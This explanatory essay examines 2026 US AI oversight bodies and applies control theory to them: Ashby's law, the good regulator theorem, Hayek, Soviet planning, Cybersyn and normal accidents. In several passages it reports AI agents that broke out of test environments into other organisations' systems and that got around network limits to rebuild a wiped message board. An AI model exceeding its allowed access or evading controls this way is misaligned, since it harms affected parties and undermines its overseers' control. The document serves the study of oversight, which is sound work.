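# How oversight bodies for powerful AI can be made to work when their design is left open

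## The oversight bodies for powerful AI and what their founders left open

An oversight body for artificial intelligence (AI) is an organisation whose job is to monitor a developer's conduct and systems and act on what it finds. A developer is a company that trains and releases AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Recent proposals mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An oversight body's mandate is the text that creates the body and states its task and powers. The mandate may be a statute, an executive order or a page of voluntary promises.

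An oversight body needs its own information, a procedure for making decisions, and the power to enforce them. Without its own information, it has to rely on what the developer tells it. If it has no procedure for making decisions, warnings can accumulate without anyone being obliged to act on them. If it cannot enforce its decisions, it can only advise.

The United States has tried several designs in three years. In 2023 President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from large AI companies, then issued an executive order that created a small AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department to write standards and test models before release. President Trump overrode the order, and the institute, since renamed, has played only a minor part in the debates of 2026, according to David Sanger's *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (2026). In June 2026 Trump ordered a new voluntary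 regime under which the government would examine frontier models before their public release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Officials met the leading companies in August to end confusion about the rules, and Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the government was not making the rulebook public. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Super Intelligence Force followed in the autumn. Both have very short mandates, so it is easy to see what their founders settled and what they left open.

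### The White House Accord, layer by layer

Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. It has one page of text and one of signatures. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI and has no technical meaning in the Accord; an executive order issued the same day gave the government 60 days to propose a federal definition. The Accord followed a series of incidents, for which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered other organisations' systems from test environments without authorisation, and similar disclosures by OpenAI and Meta.

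The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length the four "layers of controls and audits" that the signatories agreed on. The lowest layer is internal control. Each company should monitor "the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment", in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. (Alignment is, roughly, how far a model pursues what its developers want.) The accord names some subject areas and two phases of a model's life, but it sets no level at which a capability becomes too dangerous and requires no specific action after an alarming result. Luiza Jarovsky, an expert on AI governance cited in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, noted that the text does not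 define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" and that nobody has proposed a way to measure them. A smaller practical gap is that the duty to monitor covers training and deployment, while the incidents on Mascellino's list happened during testing, so only the general clause on hacking applies to them.

The next body is an internal team, which the company should "empower" to ensure that all controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended and that any issues are remedied. The word "empower" suggests authority, but the text doesn't specify any powers. A company could staff the team with the engineers who built the controls, leave a fault open for a year, and release a model over the team's objection, all without departing from the text. The phrase "as intended" also makes the developer's own intention the standard. If a developer designs a filter to catch half of all dangerous requests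 and it catches half, the filter is operating as intended and the team has nothing to report.

The third layer is an independent external auditor or evaluator with whom the company should partner. The omissions here are the most serious, since this is the only layer that brings in anyone from outside. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the Accord sets no auditor qualifications, independence standard, testing method or reporting requirements, that it does not require results to be published, and that the government neither selects nor approves the auditor. In practice the company will choose and pay the auditor. The auditor also has no enforceable right of access to documents, people, premises or the model itself, and the signatories set no date for a first audit and no interval between audits. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also leaves open whether the job is to check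 that a company follows its own procedures or to test what its model can do.

Accounts of this layer differ on whether the companies committed to embedding outside experts in their development process. Sanger writes that they did, and that the experts would have power to blow the whistle. The four layers as quoted in The Western Journal contain no such clause. Nautilus reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for permanent embedded evaluators earlier in September, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI had committed his company to them. Sanger's sentence fits those separate pledges better than it fits the Accord.

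The top layer is an independent committee of the company's board of directors. It oversees the people who run the controls, receives reports from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find. The National Law Review commentary considers this valuable because the hardest safety questions involve a conflict between unresolved test results and a large financial incentive to release the model, and the committee brings that conflict to directors whose job is to supervise management. The commentary adds that nothing prescribes how the committee should work or what it must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. The committee has no deadline and no duty to tell anyone outside the company, and the text does not specify whether "independent" means independent of management, of large shareholders, or of both.

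The Accord uses weak verbs for all four layers. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* applies the legal test used by CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments, whose security agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The Accord's signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the layers, which the writer, whose team negotiated CFIUS agreements, calls unfalsifiable. They use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. This reading is slightly too harsh, since the signatories also declare their companies committed to the controls and audits whether or not the law requires them. But that commitment is only as definite as the layers themselves. Crowell & Moring warn that the promised meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs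 have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It contains no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. Its signatories accept that "over time" it may make sense to turn its steps into law.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to deliver a report, which means by 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. As of late November 2026 there was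 no sign of a published report.

The White House has not released details about the Force, so most of what outsiders know comes from press accounts of its charter, which Hindustan Times summarises. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who directs the federal personnel office. The vice president and the defence secretary are members. The Force will look at AI risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and water, as well as biosecurity. Its report is to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The charter also proposes examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards.

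Measured against the three needs, the reported charter gives the Force little beyond a task. The Force may ask people for information, but nothing published requires them to answer. Its decisions are only recommendations. Several members run agencies with strong enforcement powers, but no public text lets the Force direct those agencies. Nobody has said whether the Force will continue after it reports. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress's authority.

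Clayton has nonetheless described a larger role. In an interview on 17 October, reported by MeriTalk (2026), he said Americans want to know that "the government is the cop on the beat". He named incident reporting as a central priority and said the Force was considering making it mandatory. As an example, he said that Anthropic's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. The government, he said, immediately told Anthropic to help those affected, patch their systems and prevent a repetition. Officials were therefore instructing a developer before any published mandate authorised them to do so. That may work for as long as the developer wants to stay on good terms with the White House. Other developers can learn little from it about what they would have to do in a similar case, or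 what would happen if they refused.

Around the time of the signing, Trump also said he was considering a committee of ten to oversee AI safety, but he named no members and did not say how it would operate, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

### Six bodies side by side

Other designs leave different questions open. The National AI Charter Act, a framework that Representative Pramila Jayapal released on 1 October 2026, covers enforcement most fully of these designs. It is modelled on the licensing of national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress itself would have to license any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, while smaller ones would need a charter from a new National AI Charter Authority. Charters would need reapproval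 every ten years, and charter fees would fund the Authority. High-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government testing facilities and receive federal approval before release. Executives would have to certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and each company would have an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board.

The framework also includes stop power, the authority to halt a training run, a release or a running system. Companies would have to maintain an emergency shutdown that federal inspectors could trigger by direct order. The framework goes well beyond safety. It would add union and public-interest seats to boards and ban owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. But Jayapal has not defined "AI company", which arguably leaves unclear whose systems the inspectors could shut down. She also has not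 explained how the ownership rules would apply to particular corporate structures, and the framework has not yet been introduced as a bill.

The Justice Department has formed its own task force. An internal memorandum of 13 October 2026, analysed in The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), directs it to organise the department's AI cases, recommend enforcement priorities and serve as the contact point for the Super Intelligence Force. Its sanctions are real because the department can prosecute. But it deals with unlawful conduct, mainly misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, so it does not cover a developer that takes large risks without breaking a law.

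Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on guidance, information requests and public disclosure, and has no penalties for private companies, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares the AI policies of seven countries and the European Union.

| Body | Information | Decision | Sanction | What is blank | Described by |
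|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors and board committees under the Accord | Reports from internal teams and an outside auditor | The company's own board committee | None | Auditor's appointment, access and method; deadlines; publication | The National Law Review |
| US pre-release review (June 2026) | Frontier models, examined before release on a voluntary basis | Government scrutiny under private rules | None known | The rulebook, at least for the public | Crowell & Moring, Nolan |
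| Super Intelligence Force | Consultation; mandatory incident reports under consideration | Recommendations to the president | None published | Legal powers; existence after the report | Hindustan Times, MeriTalk |
| Justice Department task force | Notice of AI cases from prosecutors, on request | Enforcement priorities and coordination of cases | The department's existing civil and criminal powers | Guidance on prosecutions and on judging compliance | The National Law Review |
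| National AI Charter Authority (proposed) | Government testing; quarterly sworn certifications | Charters; approval of high-risk systems before release | Shutdown and separation orders; civil penalties | Meaning of "AI company"; bill text | Broadband Breakfast |
| Japanese government under the AI Promotion Act | Requests to companies | Guidance | Public disclosure | Any consequence beyond publicity | Prabhakar and colleagues |

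The one body in the table that could stop a model exists only on paper. Some of the table's blanks are matters the founders have not decided, while others, such as the August rulebook, are matters they may have decided without telling the public. The difference is large for a developer who takes part in the discussions. Smaller developers and the public cannot tell which kind of blank they are facing, so they can neither prepare for the rule nor criticise it.

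### Why founders leave a design open

One reason is that a general text is easier to agree on. Before the signing, Amodei had called for regulation of all US frontier developers, with mandatory transparency and third-party auditing. Trump had pushed back on calls for new safety rules and wanted the companies to police themselves. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) also points to voters' growing concern before the midterm elections, which gave both sides a reason to reach some agreement. Calling for an "independent" auditor let them avoid choosing between their positions, as they would have had to if a clause had named a federal agency to appoint the auditors. The signatories have not explained their drafting, so this is an inference from public statements. It fits the fact that Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and several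 other executives came to the meeting but did not sign even this general text.

Founders tend to cite uncertainty about the technology as their reason for leaving the design open. Sanger writes that the central idea of both the 2023 pledges and the Accord is that federal rules cannot keep pace with new models, so companies should build their own systems of self-monitoring. The National Law Review argues more carefully that a regulation prescribing every technical safeguard could soon be obsolete, whereas a requirement to have effective controls and independent tests of them may remain useful. This argument is persuasive for test methods and capability thresholds, which change with each generation of models. But it does not explain why the Accord does not specify who appoints the auditor, who receives the report, or how many days a company has to answer it. The answers to those questions do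 not depend on how capable a model is, and overseers in other industries settled them long ago.

Founders may also expect better-informed people to complete the design later. Prabhakar and colleagues note that a statute can create a duty and leave later rules to define how it works, and much of the EU AI Act depends on technical standards still in preparation. Clayton has said that he expects AI governance to develop through dialogue, and he points to the risk-management models of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve. Such deferral is ordinary lawmaking when the mandate names who will fill the gap and sets a deadline. The Force at least has a deadline of 120 days. The Accord leaves the work to meetings of its six signatories, with no date, agenda or outside participants, so the companies it is meant to check will complete its design.

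### Who fills a blank

Someone has to decide the questions that a mandate does not settle. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), by the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, explains who decides when a contract leaves a question open. Hart and John Moore extended the theory in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). Contracts are incomplete because the parties cannot foresee every event, or cannot describe it precisely enough for a court to recognise it. The theory therefore divides rights over an asset into two kinds. Specific rights are those the contract assigns. Residual control is the right to decide everything else, and the theory defines ownership as having this right. If a firm leases a lorry for weekdays and the lease does not mention Sunday, the owner decides how the lorry is used on Sunday.

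In AI oversight, the assets are the model, the computers it runs on, the logs of its behaviour and the premises where the staff work, and the developer controls all of them. If the Accord does not specify whether an auditor may read the training logs or whether a release must wait for the audit, the developer decides. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, argues without the theory that the Accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

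The theory also implies that leaving access unsettled affects an overseer's work long before anyone refuses a request, because it discourages the preparation that would make a request worthwhile. As an illustration, an auditor could build a test fitted to one developer's systems at a cost of 6, and insurers and customers would pay for the findings, which are worth 10 to them. The test is worth building, but it is useless without access to the model, which the contract does not settle. Once the auditor has spent the 6, the developer can refuse access until it gets a share of the 10. If they split it evenly, the auditor receives 5 and loses 1. An auditor who foresees this never builds the test. In general, if the findings are worth *v* and the test costs *c*, an auditor who must bargain for access on these terms builds only when *v*/2 > *c*, while one with an enforceable right of access builds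 whenever *v* > *c*.

Economists have contested the theory's foundations. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that parties who can predict what is at stake for each of them can often write a contract that works as well as a complete one, even if they cannot describe future events. But their solution needs a court to enforce the contract's procedure, and the Accord has no enforcer. A more serious limit is that the theory concerns two parties bargaining over a gain they both want. A developer may want no audit, in which case there is no shared gain to divide. A government, unlike a business partner, can also change the law, so the developer keeps its residual control only as long as legislators allow it.

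The law can also place residual control elsewhere from the start, without transferring any computers. Under Jayapal's framework, a high-risk system stays off the market until a federal authority approves it. If nobody has settled how to test a new kind of model, its developer has to wait, which gives the developer a strong reason to help settle the question. Under the Accord, the developer doesn't have to wait, because release can go ahead while the question stays open. The charter has the opposite weakness, since the authority can hold back a harmless system by failing to answer.

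## What theory and history show about controlling complex systems

An authority that can keep a model off the market still has to tell dangerous models from harmless ones, and its staff did not build them. Anyone trying to control something larger and faster than themselves, such as a reactor, an economy or a navy, has this difficulty. Several fields have theories about when such control is possible. The most exact comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations.

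### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out his law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) as a two-player game on a table of outcomes. The disturbance picks a row, then the regulator sees the row and picks a column. The regulator wins if the cell where the row and column meet holds an outcome it wanted. "Variety" means the number of distinct possibilities, whether rows, columns or outcomes.

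Ashby adds one restriction, which is that no outcome appears twice in the same column. A regulator that always makes the same move therefore gets a different result for every disturbance. Under this restriction, one outcome can be the result for at most as many disturbances as there are columns. That gives the counting form of the law:

number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

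Suppose an oversight body faces twelve kinds of failure and can respond to each by warning the developer, ordering a repair, or restricting who may use the model. With three responses, it can bring at most three kinds of failure to the same outcome, so at least four different outcomes remain however it matches responses to failures. If only one outcome is acceptable, at least nine kinds of failure will end in unacceptable ones. The body would need twelve responses to bring every kind of failure to the acceptable outcome.

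Counting treats all failures alike, although some are much more common than others. The entropy form of the law allows for this. Entropy, written H and measured in bits, is the average uncertainty about something. When all possibilities are equally likely, it is the base-2 logarithm of their number. Let D be the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome, and let H(R|D) be the uncertainty about the response that remains for someone who knows the disturbance. The restriction on columns becomes the condition H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R): for a given response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Then

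H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E)

and therefore

H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R|D)]

The bracket measures how closely the responses track the disturbances. Twelve equally likely failures carry 3.58 bits of uncertainty. If the body uses its three responses equally often and always gives the same response to the same failure, the bracket is 1.58 bits, so at least 2 bits remain, equivalent to the same four outcomes as before. If the body has the same powers but cannot tell the failures apart and picks a response at random, the bracket is zero and all 3.58 bits remain. If it can only sort the failures into two equally likely groups, the bracket is at most 1 bit and at least 2.58 bits remain, equivalent to six outcomes. Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication, so by this measure an oversight body with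 strong sanctions but poor information is a weak regulator.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) applies the law of requisite variety to AI and distinguishes what a system can do from what it will do. Only responses the system will actually make count towards control, and they must match the speed and frequency of the disturbances. A power to fine that officials never use therefore adds nothing to an oversight body's variety.

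The law depends heavily on the restriction about columns, which real systems often break. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* (2001) rejects the popular version, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as its environment. Some disturbances die away without any response, because something passive absorbs them. Its example is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet usually finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. Ashby had allowed for this too. If an outcome can recur up to *k* times in a column, the minimum falls to the number of disturbances divided by the product of *k* and the number of responses. In the example above, *k* = 4 would lower the minimum from four outcomes to one.

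A body with stop power doesn't need a separate remedy for each fault, because halting a model has the same immediate result for many of them. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) makes the general point that Ashby's law ignores scale, and that a regulator able to mount a large response can work from a coarse description of a large disturbance. But halting a model also stops whatever it was doing well, and comes too late to prevent harm already done.

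Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology" and warns that treating it as an empirical truth may lead designers to miss options. Ashby had already partly conceded this, writing that the law owes nothing to experiment because it only describes which arrangements of a table are possible. Deciding what goes into the table is an empirical question, and *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) identifies how disturbances are counted as the key assumption in any real application. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a frontier model can fail, so a founder cannot use the law to work out how many inspectors or powers a body needs. The law does show why adding powers without adding information achieves little.

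### Whether a good regulator must be a model

Another claim from cybernetics concerns what a controller has to know. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, consider a system with states S, a regulator with actions R, and outcomes Z that depend on both. They call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of Z. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same system state with the same action.

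The proof is short. Suppose that in one state an optimal regulator sometimes produces outcome z₁ and sometimes z₂. Shifting some probability to whichever outcome is already more common overall would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and so lower its entropy. But an optimal regulator already keeps that entropy as low as possible, so it must produce only one outcome in each state. If several actions lead to that outcome, the regulator can drop all but one without changing the outcome, which leaves a rule that assigns one action to each state.

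Conant and Ashby's theorem proves much less than the title of their paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, suggests. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth points out that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state, and that a regulator which merely copied its input to its output would count as a "model". So would an inspector with a card that reads "red light: stop, green light: continue". Conant and Ashby themselves noted that some equally good regulators are not models, but dismissed these as unnecessarily complex. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues replace the theorem with a more general one, in which an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment. Those beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly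 on how the observer describes the regulator. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes the original theorem's premises as highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

Low entropy is also a poor definition of success for a safety body. A comment on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) discusses a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F. It counts as a good regulator under the theorem because the temperature hardly varies.

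So the theorem does not prove that an oversight body needs a detailed model of every developer. Wentworth's repaired version is more useful, showing that a regulator must keep a real model when its information arrives in stages, storing information takes resources, and later events can confront it with many different decisions. The regulator then has to retain whatever might matter to any of those decisions. An oversight body is in a roughly similar position, since it learns about a developer over months and cannot know which incident it will have to judge. By analogy, this supports having permanent staff who know the developer rather than a new panel for each incident.

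Conant and Ashby also distinguish regulation by cause from regulation by error, a distinction that holds up better against the criticism than the slogan does. A regulator that works by error responds to a disturbance only after the outcome has begun to go wrong, so some variation in the outcome always remains. A cow whose brain responds only to a fall in blood temperature must first get colder, whereas one that feels cold air on its skin can act before the fall. Incident reporting, which Clayton has named as a priority for the Super Intelligence Force, mostly works by error. It can prevent a second incident of the same kind, but to prevent the first, an overseer needs information about causes, such as which permissions a developer has given to its agents.

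### Hayek on knowledge that a centre cannot collect

Ashby's table assumes that the regulator can see which disturbance has occurred. The economist Friedrich Hayek doubted that a central authority could be in that position. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy exists only in scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces held by separate people. Much of it concerns circumstances at a particular time and place. A shipper, for instance, earns a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half-empty.

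Hayek argued that sending more reports to the centre does not solve this problem. Statistics have to lump together things that differ in location, quality or timing, and a decision may depend on those differences. Circumstances may also change while the figures are being compiled. Even honest reports cannot capture what Michael Polanyi later called "tacit knowledge", which is what people know but cannot fully put into words, such as how to recognise that a machine sounds wrong.

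Hayek's solution was to leave decisions to "the man on the spot", who could learn what he needed to know about the rest of the economy from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users economise on it without knowing why it became scarce. His diagnosis that knowledge is dispersed carries over to AI better than his solution does. A developer's engineers may know that a test result looks odd in a way that no report captures. But they can't learn from prices what losses an escaped agent would cause strangers, and their employer bears only part of those losses. Leaving the decision to the engineers uses their knowledge but also lets their employer's incentives influence the outcome.

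Hayek was also arguing about planners who have to decide what everyone should produce. An oversight body has a much smaller task, which is mainly to prevent certain kinds of harm. A fire inspector can require a clear exit without knowing how to run the restaurant. Hayek's argument therefore applies more strongly to an overseer that tries to direct a developer's research than to one that enforces a few limits.

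### Soviet planning, where targets distorted reports

The Soviet Union tested central control on the scale that Hayek had in mind. Its planning committee, Gosplan, balanced expected supplies of the main materials against expected needs, and the ministries turned the plan into targets for enterprises. Alec Nove's *The Economics of Feasible Socialism* (1983) put the number of distinct Soviet products at about 12 million. No plan could list them all, so planners set targets for aggregates such as tonnes of metal or square metres of glass.

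Managers earned bonuses for meeting the targets, so factories made sheet glass too thick when the target was in tonnes and too thin when it was in square metres. In Ashby's terms, the planners had merged many different outcomes into one number and could no longer tell a good result from a bad one.

Targets also changed what Soviet managers told the planners. Next year's target usually started from this year's result, so a factory that could make 110 units against a target of 100 had good reason to stop at about 100. Joseph Berliner interviewed émigrés for *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957) and found that managers hid spare capacity and ordered more materials than they needed. The planners therefore relied on figures that their own rules had distorted. An AI developer has a similar motive to test less thoroughly if it expects that only a worrying result will bring new duties.

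Soviet officials sometimes falsified their reports. Roy and Zhores Medvedev describe one case in *Khrushchev: The Years in Power* (1976). The party leader of the Ryazan region promised to triple its meat deliveries in 1959. Officials slaughtered dairy cows and breeding stock, bought meat in other regions, and reported success. The leader received one of the country's highest honours, but deliveries collapsed the next year and he killed himself. Mark Harrison's *Forging Success* (2011), which draws on the records of party inspectors, found that false accounting commonly involved several people working together and that offenders were often treated leniently. Superiors had their own targets to meet, so they could also benefit from a good report.

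The Soviet state had plenty of sanctions, including prison, but harsh enforcement did not make up for poor information. In some ways it made the information worse by giving people more to hide. However, a one-party state without a free press or independent courts differs from a modern regulator in many other respects, which may explain part of the result. Soviet planners also did much better in weapons and space flight, where their aims were narrow and the leadership concentrated its attention and resources on a few products it could inspect.

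### Cybersyn and the October strike

Chile tried a different approach under President Salvador Allende, whose government was nationalising much of industry. In 1971 Fernando Flores, a senior official in the state development corporation, invited the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help. Beer had applied requisite variety to organisations, as *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) notes. He thought the centre of an organisation should handle only what its parts could not.

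The project, called Cybersyn, had four components. A network of telex machines (typewriters linked by telephone-type lines) connected factories with Santiago. Statistical software looked for unusual changes in a few daily figures, such as output, raw material stocks and absenteeism. An economic simulator was meant to try out policies, and an operations room with seven chairs was meant to display the results. If the software found an anomaly, it alerted the factory first, and the alert went up a level only if the factory failed to solve the problem within an agreed time. Beer intended this to make up for the shortage of variety at the centre by keeping most disturbances from reaching it.

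The best-known test came in October 1972, when truck owners opposed to the government went on strike and shopkeepers and professionals joined them. Eden Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) describes how the government set up a command centre and used the telex network around the clock. Factories and local officials reported shortages, blocked roads and available trucks, and the centre redirected supplies. By participants' accounts, the network carried about 2,000 messages a day. The network helped the government keep essential goods moving with the trucks it still had.

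The strike tested only part of Cybersyn. The operations room was not yet in use, and people made decisions by reading messages, without the simulator. The network was useful because it carried news quickly from people on the spot to officials who could send trucks. Nobody can say how the government would have fared without it. The strike ended in November through a political settlement, after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet. By May 1973 the system included, at least to some degree, about a quarter of the nationalised enterprises. The coup of September 1973 ended the project before anyone could learn whether it would have improved ordinary management. Cybersyn is therefore decent evidence that fast communication helps in a crisis, but very weak evidence that cybernetics can be used to run an economy.

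### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) argues that some systems cannot be reliably controlled, however well people run them. These systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack or time to intervene. In a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine into a large accident. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, though they may still be rare.

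His main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Emergency pumps started, but valves in their pipes had been left closed after earlier maintenance, so no water got through. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened as designed, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, and operators took this to mean that it had closed. Another instrument appeared to show that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. More than two hours passed before someone shut a backup valve, and about half of the reactor core melted.

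Perrow argued that complex interactions require people near the problem who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires central control and immediate obedience to rehearsed procedures. Because he thought an organisation could not fully have both, he recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and accepting other risky technologies only with restrictions or improvements.

*Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (Andrew Hopkins, 2001) disputes the central example of normal accident theory and traces the accident to familiar failures of management. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. The combination of failures at Three Mile Island was hard to understand at four in the morning, but an engineer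 at the manufacturer had understood its most dangerous part more than a year earlier. The engineer urged clearer instructions, but they did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island in time.

Researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity supply. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), by Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, covers the carriers, where crews launch and land aircraft within metres of fuel and weapons, and many of the crew are young and new to the job. The researchers found that crews trained constantly and that several people checked each critical step. Decisions followed rank in routine periods, but when the pace rose, authority moved to whoever had the relevant experience, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. This is close to the combination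 of central and local control that Perrow thought impossible.

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He chose a hard case for Perrow, since the military had money, discipline and every reason to avoid an accident. Sagan still found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the alarm was wrongly wired and sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove on to the runway and flashed his lights to stop them. Sagan also found that commands concealed or explained away such events to protect their reputations, so the military learned less from them than the reliability theory would predict.

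He concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. But none of these events led to an accidental nuclear war, and a reliability theorist can count each recovery as a success. Because the two sides can interpret the same near miss in opposite ways, their dispute is hard to settle with case studies. The Berkeley findings also come from organisations that the researchers chose for their reliability. Without a comparison with similar organisations that failed, nobody can tell which of the observed habits made these organisations reliable.

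Sagan's point about concealment does not depend on who wins that dispute, and it is probably the most useful one for an oversight body. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that frequent stops may be a sign of vigilance or of weak controls earlier in the process, so an overseer learns more from the reasons for each stop than from the total. The paper also describes an AI case resembling Davis-Besse, in which OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from the company's agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. There was time to act on the warning, which suggests that at least this part of AI development was loosely coupled, and better attention to weak signals might have helped.

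### Three ways to bring a system within reach

Ashby considered what a small regulator can do about a very large system. The options he described lead to three designs for oversight, each of which changes a different part of the calculation.

A founder can give the overseer more responses. If there are twelve possible failures, increasing the responses from three to six lowers the minimum number of outcomes from four to two. In practice, the overseer needs a range of powers between sending a letter and ordering a shutdown, and enough skilled people to choose among them. Beer's method adds capacity more cheaply by having the developer's own teams handle ordinary faults and pass on only those they fail to fix. It needs a reliable rule for passing faults on, because Soviet managers also handled their problems locally and told the centre that all was well. Perrow argued that safeguards can themselves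 cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate installed as a late safety measure broke loose, blocked the coolant and caused part of the fuel to melt.

Another approach is to restrict what the system can do. If nine of the twelve failures become impossible, three responses may be enough. Ashby wrote mainly about discovering constraints, meaning regularities that make disturbances less varied than they first appear. A regulator can also impose constraints, for example by keeping an agent off the internet or denying it passwords that it does not need. However, a restricted model is less useful, and the approach works only if the restrictions hold. In the incident that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, the agents got around the network limits and built a new message board within days of OpenAI wiping the old one. An overseer that relied on those limits would then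 have had too few responses.

The remaining option is to control only a few essential variables, which for Ashby are the quantities that must stay within limits if an organism is to survive. The overseer would ignore most of what a developer does and might watch only whether models enter other people's systems, whether outsiders can steal a model, and whether the developer can still shut a model down. The White House Accord comes closest to this where it asks companies to ensure that their models do not hack. This option fits Hayek's argument best because it requires the centre to know the least, and the better Soviet record in priority sectors supports it. Its weakness is the choice of variables. At Three Mile Island the operators closely watched an indicator of the water level while the core was losing its coolant. Any measure can also become misleading once people's income depends on it,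 as happened in the glass factories.

An oversight body with a small staff should put most of its early effort into the second and third designs, because they reduce how much it has to know. It will still need extra powers to deal with failures that get past the restrictions. If it watches only a few variables, it should also inspect other things at random, or developers will learn what it never checks.

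### What the theories do not prove about institutions

Requisite variety is at best a necessary condition. A body with enough responses and enough information can still choose badly, and Ashby's table gives the regulator no reason to want the right outcome. Ashby also assumes that someone has already decided which outcomes are acceptable. People disagree about this in AI policy, as the Super Intelligence Force's instruction to study the consequences of excessive regulation suggests.

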